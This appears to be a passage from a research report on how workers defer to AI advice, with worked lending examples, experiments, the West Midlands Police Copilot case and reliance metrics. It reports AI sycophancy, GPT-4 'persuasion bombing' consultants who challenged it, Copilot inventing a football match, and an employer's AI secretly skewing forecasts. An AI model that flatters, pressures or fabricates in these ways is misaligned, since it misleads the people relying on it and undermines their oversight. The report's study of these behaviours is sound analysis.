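The AI abstained at random, and the experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who think of themselves as experts. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were rather than how accurate they were. Because all of the AI's advice was sound, the experiment could not show whether abstention reduces over-reliance. If an AI's advice is poor, getting overconfident people to accept more of it would do harm.

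A real system would abstain when it was unsure, which would also remove some bad advice. This improves decisions only if people do better alone on those cases than they would with the AI's advice. In the earlier example, the bank's AI was right on 83% of difficult loans, and the officer's review raised that to about 87%. If the AI abstained on those loans, the officer would have to get more than 87% right alone for the bank to gain. In the fact-checking experiment, withholding the AI's uncertain probabilities made almost no difference (74.7% against 74.9%).

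### Agreement

An AI may tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Like abstention, this leaves a person with her own judgment, but the AI appears to offer a second opinion. Suppose the credit officer writes, "I think this firm is sound. Do you agree?" and the AI finds reasons to agree. If the firm is insolvent, she made the mistake before asking the AI, so on the stricter definition she has not over-relied on it. But she has lost a chance to catch the mistake and will probably feel surer of her judgment. Koyuturk and colleagues observed something similar in their survival exercise, where the AI copied participants' wrong rankings.

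People may not want as much agreement as sycophantic systems give them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would ask.

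| Advisor | Recommended the decision that the person's values favoured | Argued from the person's values | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Aligned on the decision only | Yes | No | 29% |
| Aligned on the reasons only | No | Yes | 40% |

The most popular advisor used participants' own values to argue against the decision they were assumed to favour. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative they hadn't considered. However, they inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking. A participant who valued friendship may still have wanted to stay at home and prepare, in which case the supposedly contrary advisor agreed with her.

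Participants no longer had a clear favourite when they considered giving the advisors work to do, and many wanted none of them. They declined all three in 12% of choices about consulting an advisor, 27% of those about letting one draft a message and 38% of those about letting one act for them. The figures for consulting and acting are the most comparable because they cover the same six tasks, which included screening job candidates. The study measured preferences, so it can't show whether agreement makes people follow wrong advice. It suggests that people distinguish between hearing an AI's view and handing it a decision, a distinction few surveys of deference make.

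### Argument

An AI can also fail by not giving way when a user challenges its answer. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, a task much like the one GPT-4 got wrong in the 2023 experiment at the firm. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 244 consultants took part. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) reports that the analysis focused on 72 who tried to check the model's answers, and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

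When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it responded with an apology, praise for their comments and a promise to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

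The study is good evidence that asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check its work. It is weaker evidence that persuasion changed consultants' decisions, because these accounts describe the model's tactics in detail but don't report how many consultants gave in, or how many would have accepted the same recommendation from a model that answered plainly. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The researchers suggest that it behaved this way because its makers trained it to be engaging, but the chat logs alone can't confirm this.

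A useful assistant keeps its answer when the user's objection is bad and changes it when the objection is good, so objecting can help a consultant learn who is right. Users could not learn this from a sycophantic model that dropped every answer under pressure, or from a stubborn one that defended every answer.

Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral wording and having a second AI criticise the first. Checking outside the chat is the safest, because the officer who opens the accounts gets information that the model can't rephrase. A second AI may share the first one's mistakes, particularly if both work from the same summary.

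### Who the advice seems to come from

People might defer more readily to advice from an official system than to the same advice from a chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) tested this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, using an online exercise called the City Manager Game. Sixty-nine participants, who took part as a university course assignment, forecast figures such as the number of applications for a city grant, then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecast. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from the city's own AI (enterprise AI), an outside assistant (personal AI) or a human expert.

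The researchers measured reliance as the weight participants gave the advice. If a participant first forecasts 200 applications, the advice is 300 and her final forecast is 265, she has moved 65% of the way towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.65.

| Source | Weight, all forecasts fitted together | Range of uncertainty | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
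| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI appears most influential in the first column, but the ranges overlap heavily and the order is reversed in the last column. The two methods differ because the first counts forecasts that started far from the advice more heavily. Participants also all met the three sources in the same order and on different tasks. The game is therefore not good evidence that an official label makes people defer more. When both AIs gave advice, participants put a weight of 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast, so they were still using their own judgment.

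Small obstacles had a clearer effect on whether people got the personal AI's advice at all. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see it, they got it in 50.7% of rounds. With ten-character codes, they got it in only 24.6%, partly because many people tried and failed. Twenty participants never got it in the ten rounds that required a code, while three got it every time. The tasks changed along with the codes, so the longer codes may not fully explain the drop.

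Employers who design their own AI systems face a problem when employees also consult a second AI. Suppose the right forecast is 100 and the company expects a popular chatbot to answer 120. It could have its own system answer 80, so that an employee who averages the two gets 100. But an employee who never asks the chatbot sees only the misleading 80. When Liu and Sinchaisri tried such a policy, the average error was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary advice, but the true effect could have been anything from a 15.4-point improvement to a 4.5-point worsening. Participants did not know that the advice was adjusted. Even if the policy worked, employees who discovered it would have good reason to stop trusting the company's system.

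### Answering or making people think

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts some reliance on them. In the January 2026 version, whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who wants to improve needs a different kind of help. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and support people's independent thinking.

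OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, addresses the problem mainly through honesty. The 2025 versions say that models should express uncertainty where it matters and should not flatter users or agree with them automatically. They rank responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits the evidence that people follow confident errors and can neglect good advice. A model can apply it only if it can roughly estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

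Anthropic's test is harder to apply at work, where an employee and her employer may want different things. A credit officer with forty files to clear might, on reflection, be happy for an AI to assess them all. But the bank may be paying her for a second judgment, and it may need her to keep her skills for when the AI fails. An assistant with access only to her messages can't resolve this conflict. The bank could resolve it in the system's instructions, for example by telling it to show evidence but no verdict on large loans.

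MIT News reports a one-month study of how people use AI to judge news, whose researchers distinguish between AIs that "tell" and AIs that "ask". They say direct answers are more likely to encourage reliance, while questions are better at teaching people to judge for themselves but take more time and effort. The study used about 50 news items and participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and judging news is quite different from office work. Questions would also reasonably annoy someone who only wants a fact, such as an officer looking up the definition of a covenant.

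The kind of question also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared features that make users stop and think about an AI's plan before accepting a draft. Users were slightly better at judging whether the plan and draft contained errors when the feature focused on the plan's assumptions than when it posed "what if" questions. No other pair of features differed reliably. Adding a pause or a question to an assistant therefore does not guarantee that people will notice its mistakes.

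Published principles also don't guarantee how a model will behave. The consultants' chat logs show GPT-4 behaving in ways that both companies now say they want to avoid, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before it published its Model Spec, so a current model would need its own test. A researcher could give the model the same loan file many times, with the officer sometimes raising a sound objection and sometimes a mistaken one. If the model changed its answer equally often in both cases, its agreement would be worthless as a check, however modest or confident it sounded.

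## Which working conditions make deference more likely, and what reduces it?

Employees are more likely to defer to AI when the effort of checking its output outweighs the reward, which is normal in jobs that reward speed. In an experiment with 180 people, offering participants bonuses for working out answers themselves cut their reliance on the AI by more than half. However, accuracy hardly changed, and some participants found a way to collect the bonus while copying the AI. There is even less evidence for other remedies, such as protecting staff who overrule the AI.

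### Why checking rarely pays

Suppose the bank pays its credit officer $5 for every file she closes. Approving what the AI recommends takes five minutes, and assessing the firm properly takes 30. She could close five more files in the extra 25 minutes, so each proper assessment costs her $25. If the AI is right on 95% of files and she catches half of its errors, she prevents one mistake in every 40 files. The bank would have to fine her at least $1,000 per mistake for her not to lose money by checking, and more if it never discovered some of the mistakes.

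A salaried officer loses no pay by checking, but she faces much the same choice if her manager judges her by how many files she closes. The manager sees that number every evening but may not hear about a bad loan for two years.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that effort alone can make people over-rely on an AI, even when they know exactly how accurate it is. Let *t* be the chance that the AI is right and *c* the chance that the officer would be right if she worked the case out herself. A right decision earns her *R*, a wrong one costs her *L*, and working the case out takes effort worth *k*. She then does best for herself by following the AI whenever:

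*t* ≥ *c* − *k*/(*R* + *L*)

If *R* and *L* are $20 each and *k* is $10, the last term is 0.25. An officer who would be right 90% of the time working alone will therefore follow an AI that is right only 70% of the time. Confidence training would not change this, since she already knows she is better than the AI. If *R* and *L* totalled $1,000, the term would shrink to 0.01 and she would follow the AI only when it was about as good as she was.

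A bonus for right answers she works out herself can also remove the problem. It has to equal *k*/*c*, about $11 here.

### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 US participants, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. An AI suggested a category for each image and gave its confidence. Participants could accept the suggestion or categorise the image themselves, in which case the suggestion disappeared.

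One group of 60 earned 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves (a static bonus). The third group also earned 3 pence for a right answer, but could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence (a dynamic bonus). Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

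| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people usually do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
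| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced reliance, and the reductions were far too large to be explained by chance. The evidence that they improved accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the dynamic bonus as highly significant, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, a difference that small would normally be well within chance. The same is true of the seven-point gain on images where people usually do better. The analysis gave more weight to participants who provided more precise data, and it appears to have counted those weights as extra participants.

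The dynamic bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the task more demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the bonus, compared with 16.3 without one. A bank with a backlog of loan applications might reasonably prefer not to offer the bonus.

Participants with either bonus rejected far more of the AI's suggestions on images where it usually did better. This did not visibly reduce their accuracy on those images, probably because many of them then spent time reaching the same answer as the AI.

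With the static bonus, some people did this on purpose. One participant said they would "solve" the image to get the bonus even when the AI was right. The 45.4% in the table overstates this gaming, because people who honestly work out an image will often agree with the AI. But participants saw the AI's suggestion before choosing whether to solve an image, so nobody could tell an honest answer from a copied one. A bank that paid officers for independent assessments would have the same problem unless it hid the recommendation until they had answered.

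Holstein and colleagues expect such bonuses to be hardest to use where staff have fixed salaries or results take a long time to appear. Most lending has both features. The dynamic version of the bonus also needs an AI whose stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Answering before the AI does

Hiding the recommendation until the officer has answered stops her from copying it, which is the easiest way to defer. It also makes her look at the whole file instead of just the parts the AI mentions. When the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study worked without the AI's prompts, for example, they caught far more of the cancers it had missed.

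People who answer before seeing advice may hold on to their answers too firmly. Almog's freelancers and the self-rated experts in the personal finance experiment all answered first, and they rejected much of the advice even though it was usually or always right. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice straight away, so answering first may not be the cause. Still, an employer who requires staff to answer first should expect them to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

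The rule also eliminates any time savings, because an officer must assess every firm for 30 minutes before she sees the AI's recommendation. Applying the rule to one file in ten would take much less time, and the bank could use those files to measure how good its officers are without help.

### Too many approvals

An officer with an eight-hour day and 96 recommendations to sign can give each one five minutes, and asking her to be more careful doesn't give her more time. It is less clear whether haste itself makes people defer, because the time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment did not noticeably increase how often people followed wrong answers. However, some participants may have left answers blank when they ran out of time, which an office reviewer can't do because she has to sign something.

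The usual remedy is to reserve human review for cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The consultancy Deloitte recommends risk thresholds that trigger a review. It cites Amazon's distinction between decisions that are hard to reverse, which deserve slow and careful treatment, and those a team can easily undo.

Suppose 16 of the officer's 96 files are for large loans, where a bad decision costs the bank $200,000. The other 80 are for small loans, where a bad decision costs $5,000. The AI recommends approving all of them and is right about 95% of them, so on an average day the bad loans would cost $180,000. If she spends five minutes on each file and catches one error in ten, she saves the bank $18,000. If she spends the whole day on the 16 large files and catches half of the errors in them, she saves $80,000. Both figures leave out the good loans she would wrongly stop.

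Every error in the small loans then gets through. Sales staff may also learn where the threshold is and split one large loan into several small ones. The bank should say openly that nobody reviewed the small loans, because a signature on a file the officer has not read misleads the customer about who decided.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment gives some support to dividing cases between people and AI, but it sorted them by the AI's confidence, not by how serious a mistake would be. If a lender sorted loans by confidence, a large loan that the AI was confidently wrong about would not reach the loan officer, though it would if the lender sorted by stakes.

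### Targets for AI use

Some employers set targets for AI use, and the effect on reliance depends on what they count. A target for how often staff open a tool gives them a reason to open it, but perhaps not to rely on it. HR Dive's report of professionals who pretend to use AI suggests that such targets can be easy to meet without changing any decision.

A target for how often staff accept the AI's recommendations is harmful, especially when staff are good at spotting errors, because it can force them to accept recommendations they know are wrong. Suppose a bank's AI is right on 80 of every 100 loans to seasonal businesses, and the bank expects officers to accept 90% of its recommendations. An officer who could spot every error would still have to accept 10 of the 20 bad recommendations to meet the target.

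Almog's model of the Upwork freelancers also predicts that rewarding reliance on AI lowers accuracy. His experiment tested only the opposite case, in which relying on the AI looked bad, so the size of the effect of rewarding reliance is unknown. An employer who wants to know whether a tool is worth its price could count the errors it prevents and the hours it saves, which would give employees no reason to accept bad advice.

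### Who takes the blame for an override

Even an officer with plenty of time may find it safer to follow a recommendation that she thinks is wrong. If she follows bad advice, she can share the blame with the software and the people who bought it, but she alone is responsible for a mistaken override, which also leaves a record that the AI was right.

Let *q* be the chance, as she sees it, that the AI is wrong. Let *x* be the blame she would get for a mistaken override and *y* the blame for following bad advice. An officer who wants to avoid blame overrules the AI only when:

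*q* > *x*/(*x* + *y*)

If a bank officer is blamed equally for wrongly overruling the AI and for wrongly following it, she overrules it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. This is the best policy if both mistakes cost the bank the same. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame, she has to be more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong before she overrules it. An officer who is 70% sure will therefore follow it, and on such files she will make the worse decision seven times out of ten. Training her to question AI would achieve nothing, because she already thinks it is probably wrong.

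The pressure on a loan officer to defer is strongest when the AI recommends refusing a loan. If she approves it anyway and the firm fails, everyone can see her mistake. If she refuses a firm the AI recommended approving, the bank rarely finds out whether it would have repaid. Fear of blame therefore makes her more likely to confirm wrong refusals than wrong approvals, which hurts sound firms that needed a second look.

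Blaming the human reviewer for everything creates the opposite problem, because she then overrules the AI too often. If following bad advice brought three times as much blame as a mistaken override, she would overrule the AI whenever she thought it had more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Most of the advice she rejected at that level of doubt would be right.

Clear decision rights are the obvious remedy for deference. Deloitte found in earlier research that a surprising number of organisations lack them, and it recommends specifying who may override an AI and where disagreements go next. It quotes a leader who asked of AI in the workflow, "Who gets to disagree with it, and how fast?" At the insurer Liberty Mutual, one of Deloitte's examples, claims adjusters can explore scenarios with an AI and override its suggestions.

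This advice is sensible, but it comes from a firm that sells such advice, and the firm gives no figures on whether errors fell afterwards. A written right to override may also do little by itself. An officer who saw a colleague lose a promotion after using that right will give more weight to the colleague's experience than to the written right.

A bank could deal with blame more directly by judging officers on their reasoning as well as their results. A firm can fail because its biggest customer went bankrupt a month after an officer made a sound decision. If the officer is punished for that, she learns only to avoid standing out. Her manager would instead ask what she knew at the time and whether her decision followed from it.

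Older research on automation gives only partial support. Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, so responsibility for results can help too. However, those participants could see the correct information on the same screen, and results are a much fairer test of a person's decisions in that setting than in lending.

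Asking for reasons can increase deference if the bank asks only when someone overrules the AI, because disagreeing then takes an extra ten minutes of writing. The bank could avoid this by asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the AI. It could also require at least one fact from outside the AI's summary, because otherwise the officer can have the AI write the reasons too.

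### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of its view of the violence around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. The force's written advice included false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

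Two official accounts describe what happened. Cooke (2026), who then led the police inspectorate, gave its preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The Home Affairs Committee of MPs followed in February with *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), which drew on confidential evidence from the force.

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the safety group | What is known about AI |
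|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing | Inspectors found one discrepancy and nothing materially wrong in the main briefing |
| 10 October | A letter about the violence in Amsterdam | Some of its questionable claims came from an AI search, according to the Committee |
| 16 October | A second spoken briefing, at the meeting that decided on the ban | It did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | A written report for a fresh review of the ban | It repeated the errors and added a match that Copilot had invented |

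The invented November 2023 match against West Ham United received most of the attention, but that claim reached the safety group eight days after the ban. The AI-sourced claims in the letter of 10 October came before the ban. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

The evidence does not show that Copilot caused the ban. The force also expected large protests and had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force, in its assessment, to give more weight to information that fitted its existing view of the Maccabi supporters. Copilot's false claims fitted that view, which is probably one reason nobody questioned them.

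Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and attributed only one, the invented match, to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later found that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot, but did not separate all of them from the force's own mistakes. At least one error seems to have been human. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

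Whatever the source of these errors, the force could have caught many of them by checking documents it already had. Its report accused Maccabi supporters of throwing innocent people into the river. But the official Dutch reports, which the force had reviewed, recorded that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. A fixture list would have shown that the West Ham match never took place.

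The force had people whose job was to make such checks. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed its intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. According to the Committee, staff used Copilot without authorisation and did not at first tell senior officers. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament in January 2026 that the force did not use AI, and had to correct this six days later. The safety group could also have checked the material, but the Committee found that it had not challenged the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

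Whoever put Copilot's answers into the advice clearly over-relied on the tool, because better information was readily available. The commanders' mistake was to rely on a colleague's work without knowing that some of it came from an AI, so a course on the weaknesses of chatbots would not have helped them identify which sentences to doubt.

### What changed after the scandal

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) is investigating a staff member, three serving officers and Guildford, who has since retired. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to make sure that anyone had properly scrutinised the report. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

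Holding both the person who searched and the people who signed responsible avoids the common problem of each assuming that the other has checked. But it may also make staff less willing to admit that they used AI, and the force learned about Copilot too late even without that deterrent.

West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban would prevent the same mistake if everyone obeyed it, but the staff member's use of Copilot was already unauthorised. A stricter ban may mainly encourage people to hide their use of AI, and the force also gives up whatever AI could do well. The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, instead recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence work done with AI, and that members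 of safety groups declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

If staff declared their use of AI, commanders would know which claims needed another source. This works only if declaring it is safe, because staff who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI have a reason to hide it.

*West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders* (Prinsley, 2026) reports that the College of Policing released a national online course on generative AI in August 2026, built around the principle "Use. Check. Own". The principle usefully covers both errors and ownership. However, the evidence on whether courses protect people is discouraging, since wrong advice still misled many of the trained doctors in Pakistan and the trained consultants at BCG. A course is most likely to help if staff also get time to check and someone confirms that they did.

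TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports another British case, in which a senior Derbyshire detective is under investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, a suspect or victim could object that the detective did not make the decisions, even if all of them were correct.

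### What the law requires of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and overrule its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

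No employer has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

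The duties would cover only part of what the bank does. The Act's list includes AI that recommends which staff to dismiss and credit checks on individuals, but not credit checks on companies, so it doesn't cover the officer's loans to incorporated firms.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers reviewers' abilities, and a reviewer can have all of them and still approve everything. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that it could fail. Awareness of automation bias is the easiest requirement to meet and probably the least effective. Authority and support affect blame and workload more directly, although the Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may review.

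Under the UK data-protection rules in force since February 2026, a decision about someone counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person can contest it and have a human intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, says in its guidance that routinely applying an AI's recommendation does not count as meaningful involvement. It expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against the other information available and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

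If a bank manager confirms an AI's recommendation to dismiss someone but hasn't read the case, the AI has probably made the decision under UK law. His signature would not protect the bank, and an employment lawyer might well ask how many dismissal letters he signed that day and how long he spent on each.

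## How do organisations measure reliance on AI, and what do the measures miss?

Organisations can easily count how often employees use AI and how often they accept or override its output. These counts alone don't reveal over-reliance because they don't show whether the AI was right. Researchers therefore test people on cases with known answers. A firm can do something similar by tracking outcomes, having a second person review some decisions blind, or planting errors to see whether staff notice them.

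### Opinion surveys

The easiest method is to ask employees. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) includes a survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI. In it, 86% said they treat AI output as a starting point rather than a final answer and "stay responsible for the thinking". Few people would want to deny that, whatever they do in practice. Someone who usually checks AI output may also skip the check when busy, so the 86% is compatible with the KPMG and Melbourne finding that 66% of employees had used AI output without evaluating it.

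People's accounts of their own reliance on AI are somewhat related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to questions about relying on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A bank could use such a survey to compare large departments, but not to decide whether a particular credit officer relies on AI too much. Asking executives about their staff, as HFS Research did, adds another source of error.

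### Usage figures

For its report, Microsoft also examined about 105,000 Copilot chats from one week of February 2026 and classified 49% of the activity as cognitive work, such as analysing information and solving problems. It reported that the number of active agents (AI systems that can carry out multi-step tasks) had grown fifteenfold in a year. An agent counted as active if someone used it on at least one day in a 28-day period, or if it completed one task on its own.

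Neither figure shows what people did with the output. Microsoft's categories also don't separate a loan officer who asks Copilot for arguments against a loan from one who asks it whether to approve the loan. Both are using it for cognitive work, but the second is more likely to be deferring.

Employees can also inflate usage figures. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees sent just enough to meet the target, and 31% of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later cut the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect.

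Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. A manager who watched only total queries would have thought AI adoption was collapsing.

### Acceptance and override rates

An acceptance rate comes closer to measuring reliance, because it records what people did with particular suggestions. GitHub's dashboard for Copilot, its programming assistant, shows employers the percentage of code suggestions that programmers accept. But a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or reject one and type nearly the same thing. The rate also counts all accepted suggestions equally, whether they are a single bracket or a login page with a security hole.

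An override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people replace with another answer. *Human review*, a guide from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal news site, described an earlier ICO proposal that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because someone reviewing a very accurate AI should agree with it nearly all the time.

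Suppose the bank's officers override 2% of the AI's recommendations to approve or decline a loan. The table shows what that could mean for 1,000 recommendations.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Wrong recommendations the officers followed | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0 to 10 | 97% to 99% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 to 50 | 93% to 97% |
| 85% | 150 | 130 to 150 | 83% to 87% |

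If the AI is right 85% of the time, a 2% override rate is alarming, because officers who override 20 of 1,000 decisions must miss at least 130 of the AI's 150 errors. The same rate is more reassuring if the AI is right 99% of the time, since the officers may have caught all ten errors. Even then, they would also have overridden ten right answers, leaving accuracy unchanged. At worst, they caught no errors and overrode 20 right answers.

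Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out these ranges for any yes-or-no decision. In their main example, people override 30% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and their final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *o* the override rate. If *o* is no larger than the AI's error rate, final accuracy lies between:

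*a* − *o* and *a* + *o*

An override rate can also be high enough to prove that reviewers are doing harm. This happens when:

*o* > 2(1 − *a*)

If an AI's loan recommendations are right 95% of the time, loan officers who override more than 10% of them must be less accurate than the AI alone. In every 1,000 recommendations, the AI makes 50 errors and the officers make more than 100 overrides. Even if they correct all 50 errors, they also change more than 50 right answers to wrong ones. A bank can use this test only if it knows how accurate the AI is on the bank's own loans.

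### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on appropriate reliance record participants' answers before and after they see the AI's advice, so researchers can calculate measures that an employer usually can't. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of the measures below.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions |
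| Switch rate | First answers changed to match the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's |
| Weight of advice | (Final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Under-reliance | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right |
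| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong |

The agreement rate includes cases where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. The switch rate excludes these cases, so it is better evidence that the advice influenced anyone. Neither rate measures whether the advice was right.

Weight of advice, which Liu and Sinchaisri used in their forecasting game, is for numerical answers such as the size of a loan. Whether an officer gives the advice too much weight depends on how accurate she and the AI each are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is:

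*s*² / (*s*² + *m*²)

Here *s* and *m* are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the officer's and the AI's errors. If *s* is $20,000 and *m* is $10,000, the best weight to give the AI's advice is 0.8. An officer who moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice would have relied on the AI slightly too little.

The last two measures in the table come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect people to achieve that, so they call reliance appropriate if people with AI are more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

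### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams at the bank each decide 200 loan applications. For both teams, the AI is right on 160 and wrong on 40, and the officers' first answers are right on 150.

Each team's first answers differ from the AI's on 70 applications. The AI is right on 40 of these and the officers are right on 30. On ten other applications, the officers and the AI make the same mistake. Nobody changes an answer that the AI agreed with.

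Both teams switch to the AI's answer on 50 of the 70 applications and keep their own on 20. But Team A keeps 16 right answers and four wrong ones, while Team B keeps eight right answers and 12 wrong ones.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% (20 of 200) | 10% (20 of 200) |
| Agreement rate | 90% (180 of 200) | 90% (180 of 200) |
| Switch rate | 71% (50 of 70) | 71% (50 of 70) |
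| Average weight of advice | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Over-reliance | 60% (24 of 40) | 80% (32 of 40) |
| Under-reliance | 2.5% (4 of 160) | 7.5% (12 of 160) |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% (36 of 40) | 70% (28 of 40) |
| Relative self-reliance | 53% (16 of 30) | 27% (8 of 30) |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 86% (172 of 200) | 78% (156 of 200) |

The weight of advice on a yes-or-no decision is one if the officer switches and zero if she doesn't, so its average equals the switch rate.

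Team A is more accurate than the AI alone (80%) and its own officers alone (75%), while Team B is less accurate than the AI. A dashboard that showed only the first four measures would make the teams look identical. Team B switches to the AI's answer on 70% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 73% of those where it is wrong, so it can't tell good advice from bad. Ordering Team B to override more often would not help, because ten more overrides in the same proportions would correct four errors and introduce six.

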